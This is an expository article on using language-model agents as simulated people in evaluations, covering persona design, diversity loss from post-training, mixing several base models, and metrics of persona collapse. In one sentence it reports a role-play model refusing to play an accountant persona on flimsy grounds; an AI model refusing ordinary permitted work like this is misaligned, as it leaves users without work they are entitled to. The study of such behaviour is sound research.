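# Using several language models to make simulated agents more diverse in evaluations

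## What simulated agents are and why evaluators want them to differ

A simulated agent is a language model playing the part of a person. Researchers and companies use groups of these agents in place of people to test an AI assistant, a website's rules or a theory about how societies behave. The practice has roots in agent-based modelling, which simulates a society through its individual members. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, trace that method to Thomas Schelling's segregation models of the early 1970s. The individuals in such models mostly followed a few if-then rules, and social scientists doubted that they behaved much like real people. From 2023 onwards, modellers began to replace the rules with language models, which can hold a conversation, argue, and react to events that nobody wrote a rule for.

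That made individual agents far more lifelike, but most researchers run every agent in a group on the same language model, and the agents then tend to behave alike even when their descriptions differ. To make the agents more diverse, some evaluators assign them different models.

### How a simulated agent works

A simulated agent is built on a *base model*, the language model that produces the agent's words and actions. Some papers call it the backbone. Others use "base model" to mean a model that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions.

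The evaluator writes a *persona*, a description of the person the agent should play, into the prompt, the text that the base model reads before it answers. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) lists demographic, psychological and behavioural attributes as the usual contents of a persona. *AgentWorld* (2026) starts from five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each standard personality dimension, and converts them into descriptions ranging from "very low" to "very high". For example, agreeableness of 0.1 with neuroticism of 0.9 describes a confrontational customer who is quick to react. The attributes can also come from real data. In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025) took ages, incomes and political leanings from a large American survey and personality scores from Reddit users, because they knew of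 no single dataset that covered both.

A persona changes the prompt but not the model. If an evaluator gives a hundred personas to one base model, the hundred agents are all the same model run with different instructions.

Many agents also have a memory. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the surrounding program stores what has happened to the agent and adds the relevant part to later prompts. In the forum that Fidone and colleagues built, an agent that posts something toxic can receive a moderator's message, which is then in its memory when it writes again.

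A loop of observing and acting turns all this into behaviour. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026), for example, runs a small social network for 100 steps. At each step the program activates roughly 30 percent of the agents at random. An active agent receives a recap of its recent activity and the replies it got, a one-line reminder of its persona, and a feed of other agents' posts. It can then open a post, write a comment or publish something new, and whatever it writes becomes available to the others at the next step. Agents can often do nothing as well. In the Reddit-like forum of *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a typical agent checks its mentions, shares a link and then lurks. A simulated survey respondent just answers a questionnaire, and the prompt for each new question includes a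 few of its earlier answers.

Evaluators use such agents in different ways. A simulated customer, or *user simulator*, can test an AI assistant. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has a language model play the customer and scores the assistant on whether the company's database ends up in the right state. A simulated forum can test a moderation rule. Fidone and colleagues do this by running the same conversations twice, once with the rule and once without it. Simulated survey respondents can fill in a questionnaire alongside or instead of a human sample. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) describes this practice as increasingly common in fields such as polling and market research.

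Simulated agents appeal to evaluators mostly for practical reasons. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that recruiting real users for every test is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat.

### When all the customers are alike

Suppose a telephone company builds an assistant to deal with broken connections and tests it on 100 simulated customers. The personas differ in age, job and home town, but they all run on one base model and all turn out patient and articulate. They describe the fault in full sentences, supply the account number when asked, and wait. The assistant solves 96 cases and the company launches it. One real customer then types only "internet dead again". Another reads the serial number off the wrong box, and the assistant, which never had to check for this mistake in testing, resets a neighbour's line.

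If 40 in every 100 real customers are curt or confused, and the assistant succeeds with 30 percent of them and 96 percent of the patient ones, its overall success rate is 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 30, or about 70 percent. Testing on 10,000 more patient customers would have made the 96 percent figure more precise without revealing this lower overall rate.

Published tests show the same pattern on real benchmarks. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, found that existing simulators produced almost only cooperative customers, and built simulators of difficult ones. Some of these simulated customers send messages such as "Book train, 2" or break off mid-word, while a tracking module ensures that they still deliver every fact the task requires. On a set of travel and restaurant bookings, these clipped messages cut the success rate of one small assistant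 model, Qwen3-30b-a3b, from 48.3 to 26.1 percent. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell only from 92.7 to 88.2 percent. On a second benchmark, the same Qwen model did slightly better with the clipped messages than without them. Evaluators can hardly predict these effects, so they have good reason to test for them.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, went further by repeatedly rewriting the simulated customer's persona to make a particular assistant fail. They excluded conversations in which the customer broke the task itself. The resulting customers tend to give little information at a time, or to ask for one thing and then another. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 81.5 percent on telecom-support tasks with the benchmark's default customer, but 56.2 percent with the rewritten persona.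 Scores fell in all 28 combinations of assistant and task domain, by a median of 22.9 points.

The procedure deliberately searches for customers whom an assistant handles poorly, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how often such people would call. It also doesn't measure how much the default customers differ from real ones. But a high score with cooperative customers clearly leaves a lot unmeasured.

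Checking the simulated customers for mistakes does not solve this. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), where a language model again plays the customer, annotators read 194 conversations and found only 4 in which the customer made an error that could cause the task to fail, but customers who make no errors can still all behave alike.

### Personas, temperature and models

The most obvious remedy is to write more varied personas. Another is to raise the *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate. Before drawing one, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80 percent to "yes" and 20 percent to "no". At T = 1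 nothing changes. At T = 2 the split becomes 67 to 33, and at T = 0.5 it becomes 94 to 6.

A higher temperature makes responses more varied but usually less coherent; Fidone and colleagues chose 0.8 by hand as a compromise between quality and diversity. It also loosens every choice the model makes, including those unrelated to the customer's character. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) raises the stronger objection that repeated calls to one instruction-tuned model do not amount to draws from a population, even when the model can describe that population. The setting is also not always available. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, and Anthropic rejects any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

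A result from Xie and colleagues suggests that the remaining factor, the base model, also matters. They took personas that their search had found with GPT-5.4 playing the customer, and had two other models play them against the same assistant. On the telecom tasks, the personas lowered the assistant's score by 25.3 points with GPT-5.4 as the customer, but by only 4.3 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and 4.9 with Claude Sonnet 5. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, since the search had fitted the personas to GPT-5.4's way of playing them, and Xie and colleagues did not measure how closely each model kept to its persona. Still, the wording of a persona evidently does not fully determine how the agent will behave.

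A *single-model population* is a group of agents that all run on the same base model. A *mixed-model population* runs on two or more, and its *mixing weights* are the shares of agents assigned to each model. The same term also covers the shares assigned to each persona. Roytburg and Ippolito, for instance, divide their personas into equal groups, give each group a different base model, and rotate the models from run to run to separate each model's effect from that of the personas assigned to it.

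Some companies already mix models commercially. Synthetic Users, which sells interviews with simulated consumers, says in *Introducing Shuffle v2* that it switches among GPT, Gemini, Mistral, Claude, Llama and others because any single model limits realism and has its own biases. This is the company's own account and isn't evidence that the switching works.

### Diversity, balance and fidelity

Evaluators can want varied agents for two reasons that are easy to confuse. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) observes that some researchers use personas only to get more diverse output, without much concern for accuracy, while others want the persona's answers to be right.

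*Diversity* is how much the agents' answers or actions differ from one another, whether or not they resemble human ones. *Fidelity* is how closely the agents' behaviour matches that of the real people they represent. A population has *balance* when no base model dominates it or its interactions, either because too many agents use that model or because its habits prevail.

A population can have any one of these and lack the other two. The telephone company's real customers are a mixture of patient, curt and confused people. If the company runs 95 agents on one model and 5 on another, with personas that range from pirates to Victorian butlers, the agents are diverse, but they don't resemble its customers and nearly all of them come from one model. If it instead splits the agents evenly between two models, and both halves say equal amounts but produce the same patient, articulate customer, the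 population is balanced but neither diverse nor similar to the real mixture of customers.

Simulated agents can have fidelity without being diverse or balanced. Suppose the company also runs a hotline for its own engineers, who all report faults in one fixed form: site code, fault code, name. A hundred agents on a single base model that all use this form would match the real callers very well, and there would be no sense in making them more diverse, because the engineers are not.

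Equal mixing weights do not guarantee balance. In Roytburg and Ippolito's network, every model had the same number of agents, but one model's posts drew well over their share of the comments.

Kumagae and Kaneko quantify the difference between diversity and fidelity. They treat each survey respondent as a point whose position depends on all of that person's answers together. To calculate what they call the respondent coverage gap, they measure the distance from every real respondent to the nearest simulated one, take the 95th percentile of these distances, and divide it by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A value near 1 means the simulated group covers the real one about as well as a second human sample would. A higher value means some real people have no simulated counterpart close by. For a second measure, the off-support ratio, they use the distance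 from each simulated respondent to the nearest real one, with the same denominator. A ratio well above 1 means some simulated respondents are unlike anyone in the human sample.

Their toy example, with 50 real and 50 simulated points, shows why an evaluator needs both the coverage gap and the off-support ratio. One simulated group is clustered in the middle of the human points, and another lies partly outside them, yet their coverage gaps are nearly the same, at 2.06 and 2.17. The off-support ratio distinguishes them. It is 0.55 for the first group, which is realistic but narrow, and 2.24 for the second. More variety might help the first group, but the second already varies in the wrong way, and more of that variation would make it worse.

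Fidelity also requires more than seeming human. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations built on language models and found that many developers relied on subjective judgments of whether the behaviour was believable. A fluent model can produce believable behaviour without matching any actual group.

Simulated agents can match real data at one level and fail to match it at another. Zhou and colleagues distinguish population-level fidelity from fidelity within a single conversation. At the population level, the agents as a group have to match real users in how they introduce requirements, respond to errors and decide that the work is done. Within a conversation, each agent has to keep the goal, constraints and manner of the particular person it represents. If 30 of 100 real customers want a refund and 30 of their simulated counterparts ask for one, the totals agree even if those 30 agents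 represent customers who didn't want one.

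## Why copies of one model behave alike, and what other models can add in theory

A language model acquires its habits in two stages. During *pretraining* it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. During *post-training* its developers turn it into an assistant, usually by training it on example answers and then rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. Researchers attribute the similarity of simulated agents to one of these stages, or to personas that are too weak to override the model's habits. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and it affects what an evaluator can expect from adding a second model, which helps only if its habits differ from the first model's.

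### The average persona

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that a language model playing many people tends to act as an "average persona", giving the responses that are typical of a population and few of the others that real people give. To diagnose the problem, they look separately at the mean and variance of the simulated group's behaviour. The *mean* is the group's average behaviour. The *variance* is the average squared distance from that mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, expresses the spread in the original units.

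A simulation can match the mean of human behaviour but have too little variance. Wu and colleagues give the example of a game in which everyone picks a number and tries to come closest to two-thirds of the average. GPT-4's choices peaked at 33, 50 and 66, as human choices did, but it picked other numbers far less often than people did. Wu and colleagues think such a simulation can still show the general pattern of a group's behaviour, though not exact proportions or individual decisions. The mean can also be wrong, as in opinion surveys where models trained on human feedback lean liberal. Wu and colleagues consider a simulation with both the wrong mean and too little variance a poor guide to real societies.

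Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared the agents with a human benchmark. All 14 checked the mean, but only 9 checked the variance, and 7 of those found less variance than in humans. The shortfall appeared at temperatures of 0 and 1, with sparse and detailed personas, and in groups of two agents and of about a million. Wu and colleagues infer that low variance is a basic property of current models. Nine studies that differ in almost every respect can't prove this, but they make it unlikely that one bad setting is the cause.

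Simulated answers can vary much less than human answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a median ratio of simulated to human standard deviation of 0.49 on one dataset of social-science experiments. Since variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical simulated group had about a quarter of the human variance.

Wu and colleagues suggest judging whether this matters by imagining that every agent behaves like the average person and asking whether the simulation could still answer the research question. For many questions about crowds, it could not. They cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, in which each person joins in once enough others have. If 100 potential protesters have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first joins unprompted, the second follows, and so on until all 100 have joined, but if everyone has the average threshold of 49.5,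 nobody joins.

### Rewarding likely text

Wu and colleagues trace the average persona to pretraining. They argue that rewarding a model for giving existing text a high probability favours common expressions and suppresses unusual ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same objective penalises a model for exaggerating what is common. Suppose 70 of every 100 writers end a sentence with "yes" and 30 with "no". The model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the word the writer used. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "yes" its true probability of 0.7, and rises to 0.93 when the model gives it 0.95.

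Pretraining could still reduce the agents' diversity in other ways. The training data contains few examples of rare viewpoints, and people who write a lot online don't represent the public as a whole. How much this contributes is conjecture, and tests of pretrained models suggest that much of the reduction happens after pretraining.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports one such test, in which models had to answer in stated proportions, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, over 200 separate calls. The test measured error as the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated proportions. Pretrained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 had an average error of about 0.2, and all three failed on the two uneven five-option targets. After post-training, the errors rose to 0.34, 0.45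 and 0.54.

### Rewarding preferred answers

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce a target answer for each prompt. If a prompt has only one target answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Preference training often follows. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings, or rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

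Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the standard solution to this problem. The ideal trained model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

p(y) × exp(β × r(y))

where p(y) is the answer's probability before this training, r(y) is its reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose two answers start at 50 percent each, and one earns a reward just 0.1 higher. At β = 10 that answer rises to 73 percent, and at β = 50 to 99.3 percent.

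A slim majority of raters can thus lead the model to give their preferred answer almost every time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups of people disagree, the model gives the majority's answer a probability far higher than the share of people who prefer it. Under the same formula, an answer that was 20 times as common as another stays 20 times as common if both earn the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that, under common settings, the objective concentrates the model on one high-reward kind of answer, whichever algorithm the developer uses.

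Raters may also add a bias. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and found that raters still tended to score the more predictable answer as more helpful. If the reward includes a bonus for predictable text, training raises each of the pretrained model's probabilities to a power greater than 1. With a power of 3, a 60–40 split between two equally useful answers becomes 77–23. Lowering the sampling temperature to one-third would have the same effect on that split, but training changes the model itself. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias in the ratings directly, but how much it narrows finished models' output is still an inference from the formula.

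Experiments on OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, support the general case against post-training. In the test of stated proportions, its error rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. By contrast, Qwen2.5's error fell from 0.203 to 0.168 after continued pretraining on text without instructions.

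The training data matter too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared three lines of a later model, Olmo 3, all trained from the same pretrained version. It measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. Two lines that went through supervised fine-tuning kept 38 and 34 percent of the pretrained model's diversity, while lines that skipped it and used only reinforcement learning kept 93 percent on average. One of the two fine-tuned lines learned from the written reasoning of two other models, and nearly all of its loss came during fine-tuning. The other was trained on more varied data and also lost a good deal of diversity during preference training.

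Some of the lost diversity came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 percent of the drop remained on an instruction-following benchmark, but 38 percent remained on a coding benchmark. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can raise a model's diversity when it is too low or reduce it when it is too high, depending on the model and the data.

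Post-training clearly narrowed most of the open models in these tests, but it is not yet clear which component of post-training is responsible. The comparisons between pretrained and finished versions mostly involve small models, because few developers release both versions of a large one.

### What a persona changes

In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) tested whether varied personas undo this narrowing. They asked ten small open models which colour goes with each of 199 words. Each simulated person answered twice, which makes it possible to tell a group of different individuals from a group in which everyone is equally unsure. If one person's two answers differ as much as the answers of two different people, the individuals are interchangeable.

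Humans scored 15.82 on the resulting measure, and no model reached that. Models with preference training generally scored no higher than their counterparts without it, except for those built on Google's Gemma at some temperatures. Putting an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia before the question increased diversity more than a persona did.

On this evidence, a persona shifts one shared distribution only slightly. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) found a stronger effect in newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The study built each of 14,000 simulated respondents from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Those attributes accounted for 19 percent of the variance in the real people's answers, and produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance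 in the models' answers as in the human ones.

If anything, these personas shifted the answers too far, but the simulated respondents lacked the variation found among people who share a profile. Repeated runs of the same persona produced only 12 percent as much variance as real people show around the answer their attributes predict. A similar follow-up to the test of stated proportions used real survey questions. When GPT-4o received the same persona and question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57 percent of cases.

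Both results make sense if a persona affects answers mainly when it includes details closely related to the question. Suchecki and Florès found that the models relied heavily on such details, especially personal values. Age, job and home town have little to do with the colour of chalk. A persona can then shift the centre of a model's answers a long way and still leave very little spread around it. Suchecki and Florès consider post-training a plausible reason for the missing spread, but they can't confirm it from their data.

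Dierking and colleagues showed experimentally that post-training can make a model worse at adopting a view. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. The trained side quickly became the default. With more training, the models increasingly failed to take the other side even when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer belonged to it. Few of the failures were outright refusals. The training was deliberately one-sided, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim that it describes commercial models. But an agent with a minority view in its persona could give the majority's answer in the same way.

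### The variance of a mixture

Other base models could add some of the variation that personas and repeated runs do not. Suppose each agent has 10 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common fund. Model i runs a share wᵢ of the agents, and its agents contribute μᵢ on average, with variance σᵢ². The mean contribution across all agents is μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ.

If an agent on model i contributes x, its distance from the population mean has two parts:

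x − μ = (x − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − μ)

Squaring this gives (x − μᵢ)² + 2(x − μᵢ)(μᵢ − μ) + (μᵢ − μ)². Now average over all the agents on model i. The opening term becomes σᵢ², and the middle one disappears, because x − μᵢ averages zero. Adding up the models in proportion to their shares gives

variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

or the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means.

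If three equally weighted models have means of 8, 5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 each, the population mean is 5. The model means lie 3, 0 and 3 away from it, so the variance between models is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6. Adding the variance of 1 within each model gives a total of 7. With weights of 80, 10 and 10 percent, the population mean rises to 7.1 and the total variance falls to 4.69.

| Weights on the models with means 8, 5 and 2 | Population mean | Variance within models | Variance between models | Total variance |
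|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One-third each | 5 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 7.1 | 1 | 3.69 | 4.69 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50%, 0%, 50% | 5 | 1 | 9 | 10 |

If all three models had the same mean, the variance between them would be zero and the total variance would stay at 1, no matter how many companies the models came from. The formula doesn't include the number of agents.

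The variance between models can appear exactly where Suchecki and Florès found a gap. If three models are given the same persona of a 40-year-old nurse and contribute 8, 5 and 2 tokens, the simulated nurses differ from one another, as real nurses do.

More variance isn't always better, though. The highest total variance in the table comes from dropping the middle model, which removes nearly all the moderate contributors. An evaluator therefore needs human data to choose the weights. *Prompts to Proxies* (2025) describes a similar approach for simulated survey respondents, which creates a range of agents and then uses regression to pick and weight a small set whose combined answers match those of the target population.

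### What mixing cannot supply

The gain depends on the distance between the models' means, which may be small because models can share the same habits. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining models may not bring true diversity when their training overlaps. Asking models to play people may make them even more alike. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) found that the variance among 50 models' questionnaire answers was about 61 percent lower when the prompt asked for a simulated human than when it was neutral. The same percentage cut in the token example would reduce the variance between models from 6 to 2.3 and the total variance from 7 to 3.3.

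Mixing models doesn't add behaviour that none of them produces. The share of agents in a mixture who behave a certain way is a weighted average of the shares in each model, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Suppose a quarter of real people contribute nothing. If each model's contributions follow a bell curve and the program rounds them to whole tokens, only about 2 percent of agents in an equally weighted mixture contribute nothing. Running every agent on the least generous model would raise that to only 7 percent. Similarly, no choice of weights can take the mean contribution below 2 or above 8 tokens. These limits are strict only for agents that answer separately, since agents that interact may lead one another to behave in ways they wouldn't alone.

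Even a mixture that matches the human variance can have the wrong shape. The 100 protesters with thresholds from 0 to 99 have a variance of 833. Three models whose agents all had thresholds of about 14, 50 and 85 respectively would give almost the same variance, but the agents would form three clumps and nobody would start the protest. Clumps also become more obvious as agents answer more questions. In the token example, neighbouring models are 3 standard deviations apart and their agents overlap a little. If the models differed that much on each of 15 questions, with independent variation on each, the centres of neighbouring clumps would be 3 × √15, or about 11.6, standard deviations apart, with almost no agents between them. An evaluator therefore has to compare whole distributions, and preferably whole sets of answers, with human ones.

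Differences between agents may also come from the model rather than the persona. Suppose the model with a mean of 8 plays all the pensioners and the model with a mean of 2 plays all the students. The simulated pensioners then look 6 tokens more generous, although neither model treats the two groups differently. Giving each model an equal share of both groups removes this false difference, but a student's generosity still depends on which model plays them. In Roytburg and Ippolito's network, the base model accounted for more of the variation in how many comments agents wrote per post than the persona did. This may not matter to an evaluator who only wants a varied set of test customers, but it should concern a researcher studying how age or income affects generosity. Variation between models makes the group look more human but contains no information about the effects of age or income.

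## Experiments on populations built from a single model

How much diversity a second model can add depends on how narrow the population is without it. Researchers measure this narrowness by having one model play many personas and comparing the spread of its answers with the spread of real people's answers.

### Persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, built personas from 26 attributes, including age, occupation, social class, hobbies and the five standard personality traits. They drew 2,000 random combinations and kept 1,144 after removing those that were incomplete or contradictory, such as a five-year-old accountant. Eight models, four of them built for role play, each played every persona. Each agent filled in a personality questionnaire of 44 statements, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times. Xiao and colleagues also had questionnaire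 answers from 2,058 Americans.

In experiments on populations built from a single model, researchers found what they call *persona collapse*, where agents with different personas cluster on a few similar patterns of behaviour. In one example, the most conservative and most liberal personas played by Qwen3-32B mostly gave the same neutral answer to a sensitive moral question.

The collapse is measured by treating each respondent's 44 answers as the coordinates of a point and comparing the cloud of simulated points with the cloud of human points.

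*Coverage* is the share of real people who have a simulated respondent nearby. "Nearby" means no further away than the person's k-th nearest human neighbour, for a fixed k:

coverage = (1/N) × Σⱼ 1[ d(j, simulated) ≤ rₖ(j) ]

N is the number of real people, d(j, simulated) is the distance from person j to the nearest simulated respondent, and rₖ(j) is the distance from person j to the k-th nearest other person. The bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. People with unusual answers are easier to cover than people with common answers because their neighbours are farther away, so a simulated respondent doesn't have to come as close.

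The *Hopkins statistic* measures clumping. Pick some random locations in the region that the simulated respondents occupy, and add up the distances from each location to the nearest respondent. Call the total U. Then pick the same number of simulated respondents and add up the distances from each to its nearest neighbour. Call that total W. The statistic is

H = U / (U + W)

If the points are scattered at random, U and W are about equal and H is about 0.5. If they form tight clumps, most random locations fall in the gaps between clumps, so U is much larger than W and H approaches 1. If they are regularly spaced, as in a grid, H moves towards 0.

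*Local intrinsic dimension* estimates in how many independent directions respondents vary. Along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a flat surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2 to the power d. The estimate works backwards from the distances. If rₗ is the distance from a respondent to its l-th nearest neighbour, then

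dimension = −1 / (average of ln(rₗ / rₖ) for l from 1 to k − 1)

When respondents lie on a line, the neighbours are spread evenly between the respondent and the k-th neighbour, so the average logarithm is about −1 and the estimated dimension is about 1. With more dimensions, most neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th, so the ratios are closer to 1, their logarithms are closer to 0, and the estimate rises. Coverage can be misleading without this estimate. Xiao and colleagues draw a single winding line that covers 89 percent of a cloud of human points, although respondents on a line differ in only one way.

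The table also gives the effective number of answer options, 1 / Σp², where p is the share of respondents who choose each option. This number is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if all five options are equally popular.

| Respondents | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Local dimension | Options in effective use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
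| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 1.36 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

No model comes close to the human figures in every column. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, has the best coverage, and about 80 percent of the Americans have a simulated respondent near them, but its dimension of 7.3 is about half the human 14.4. Six of the others have dimensions between 4.6 and 6.8. One likely reason for the low dimensions is that the questionnaire measures five traits and each persona states a level for all five. An agent can answer every statement about sociability from the one level in its persona, whereas real people who are equally sociable overall still answer individual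 statements differently.

MiniMax-M2-Her, one of the role-play models, would rank first on diversity alone because it has the highest dimension and no clumping, but it covers only 6 percent of the real people. Its agents use the five options almost equally. Random answers would look much the same, and would also produce a high dimension and a Hopkins statistic near 0.5. The model followed its personas poorly, and its three introductions for one persona differed in style almost as much as introductions for different personas. Most of its variety is therefore probably noise.

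Models that follow their personas closely exaggerate them. In every model whose questionnaire scores correlated above 0.9 with the assigned trait levels, the "high" and "low" personas were more than 6 standard deviations apart. Xiao and colleagues point out that human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations. That comparison is rather harsh, because groups such as men and women are defined by something other than the trait. If people are instead grouped by a trait that follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds are about 4 standard deviations apart. Qwen3-32B's gap of 13.7 is still more than three times as wide.

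How much a model's agents differ also depends on the task. CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer to 83.7 percent of the personality questions, but had the highest dimension on the moral dilemmas, at 45.3. Qwen3-4B had the lowest dimension on the dilemmas, at 15.1, and all its agents gave the same answer on 17 of the 131. Xiao and colleagues had no human answers to the dilemmas, so a high dimension could again be noise. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a base model that produces diverse agents on one task will do so on another.

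Some of the personas' attributes also affected behaviour more than others. On the moral dilemmas, political ideology explained at most 0.5 percent of the variance in any model's answers. In the self-introductions, a keyword search found the agent's gender in 89 percent of texts and its country in 86 percent, but its age in only 30 percent and its social class in 23 percent. A group like this looks diverse in the attributes that are easiest to check, such as gender and country. HER-32B refused to play one accountant, partly on the grounds that a neurotic and disagreeable person might not have a stable accounting career.

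### Why more personas and more training did not help

Enlarging the population did little to fill the gaps. Xiao and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas. The human figures levelled off quickly, while the models' coverage and dimension rose slowly and stayed far below them, and the models' clumping got worse. Most new personas evidently land in existing clumps.

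Training a model to play personas didn't help either. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B further trained on characters from literature. That training cut coverage from 0.47 to 0.16, raised the Hopkins statistic from 0.69 to 0.91, and made the model follow its personas less closely. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B similar training, and its coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56. HER-32B, which also went through reinforcement learning, had more dimensions than either but a coverage of only 0.38.

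Xiao and colleagues don't establish why persona training narrows a population. A plausible explanation is that it rewards a model for portraying one character convincingly, but not for making many characters differ from one another. Their evidence comes from two training pipelines, which is too few to show that persona training always has this effect. Training that scored whole groups of agents against human data might produce more varied populations.

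The personas themselves probably cause some of the clumping, since each trait has only three levels and the levels are combined at random. The human sample is entirely American, while the personas come from several countries. Xiao and colleagues expect that a worldwide sample would be even harder to cover. Most of the models they tested have 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the evidence on those models comes from other studies.

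### How much of the spread in survey answers survives

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. They gave the model 14 demographic facts about each of 2,012 respondents in Singapore and generated 30 simulated versions of each respondent. On 27 questions about immigration and ethics, the simulated averages were moderately accurate, typically about 0.4 human standard deviations off, but the simulated answers varied much too little. Their standard deviation was on average 24 percent of the human one when GPT-5.4 answered in small blocks of questions, and 23 percent when it completed the whole questionnaire in one call. Lam and colleagues also call these figures variance, but 24 percent of the human standard deviation corresponds to only about 6 percent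 of the human variance.

The simulated answers to eight questions had a standard deviation of 0.00. One of these questions asked whether claiming government benefits without being entitled to them is ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Real Singaporeans averaged 2.51, with a standard deviation of 2.20, while the simulated ones all answered 1. On homosexuality, which divides opinion in Singapore, GPT-5.4's answers had up to 70 percent of the human standard deviation. The spread seems to disappear mainly on questions with one clearly respectable answer.

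*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Three models predicted how roughly 600 real respondents to a Taiwanese election survey had answered 14 questions. The models' predictions kept 85 percent (gpt-oss-120b), 84 percent (Qwen3.5 27B) and 67 percent (Gemma 3 27B) of the human standard deviation. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, kept 72 percent, although Ku and colleagues had trained it on about 960 people from the same survey. They conclude that some loss of spread comes from the task of predicting individuals and is not unique to language models.

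That conclusion is sound, but a random forest is a weak benchmark for spread because it is designed to predict accurately. If 70 of every 100 people with a certain profile say "yes", the most accurate guess for each of them is "yes", which is right 70 percent of the time but has no spread. The random forest predicted 58.3 percent of the answers exactly, against 52.1 percent for the best language model. A simulated population should have as much spread as real people, and on average all three models still had less.

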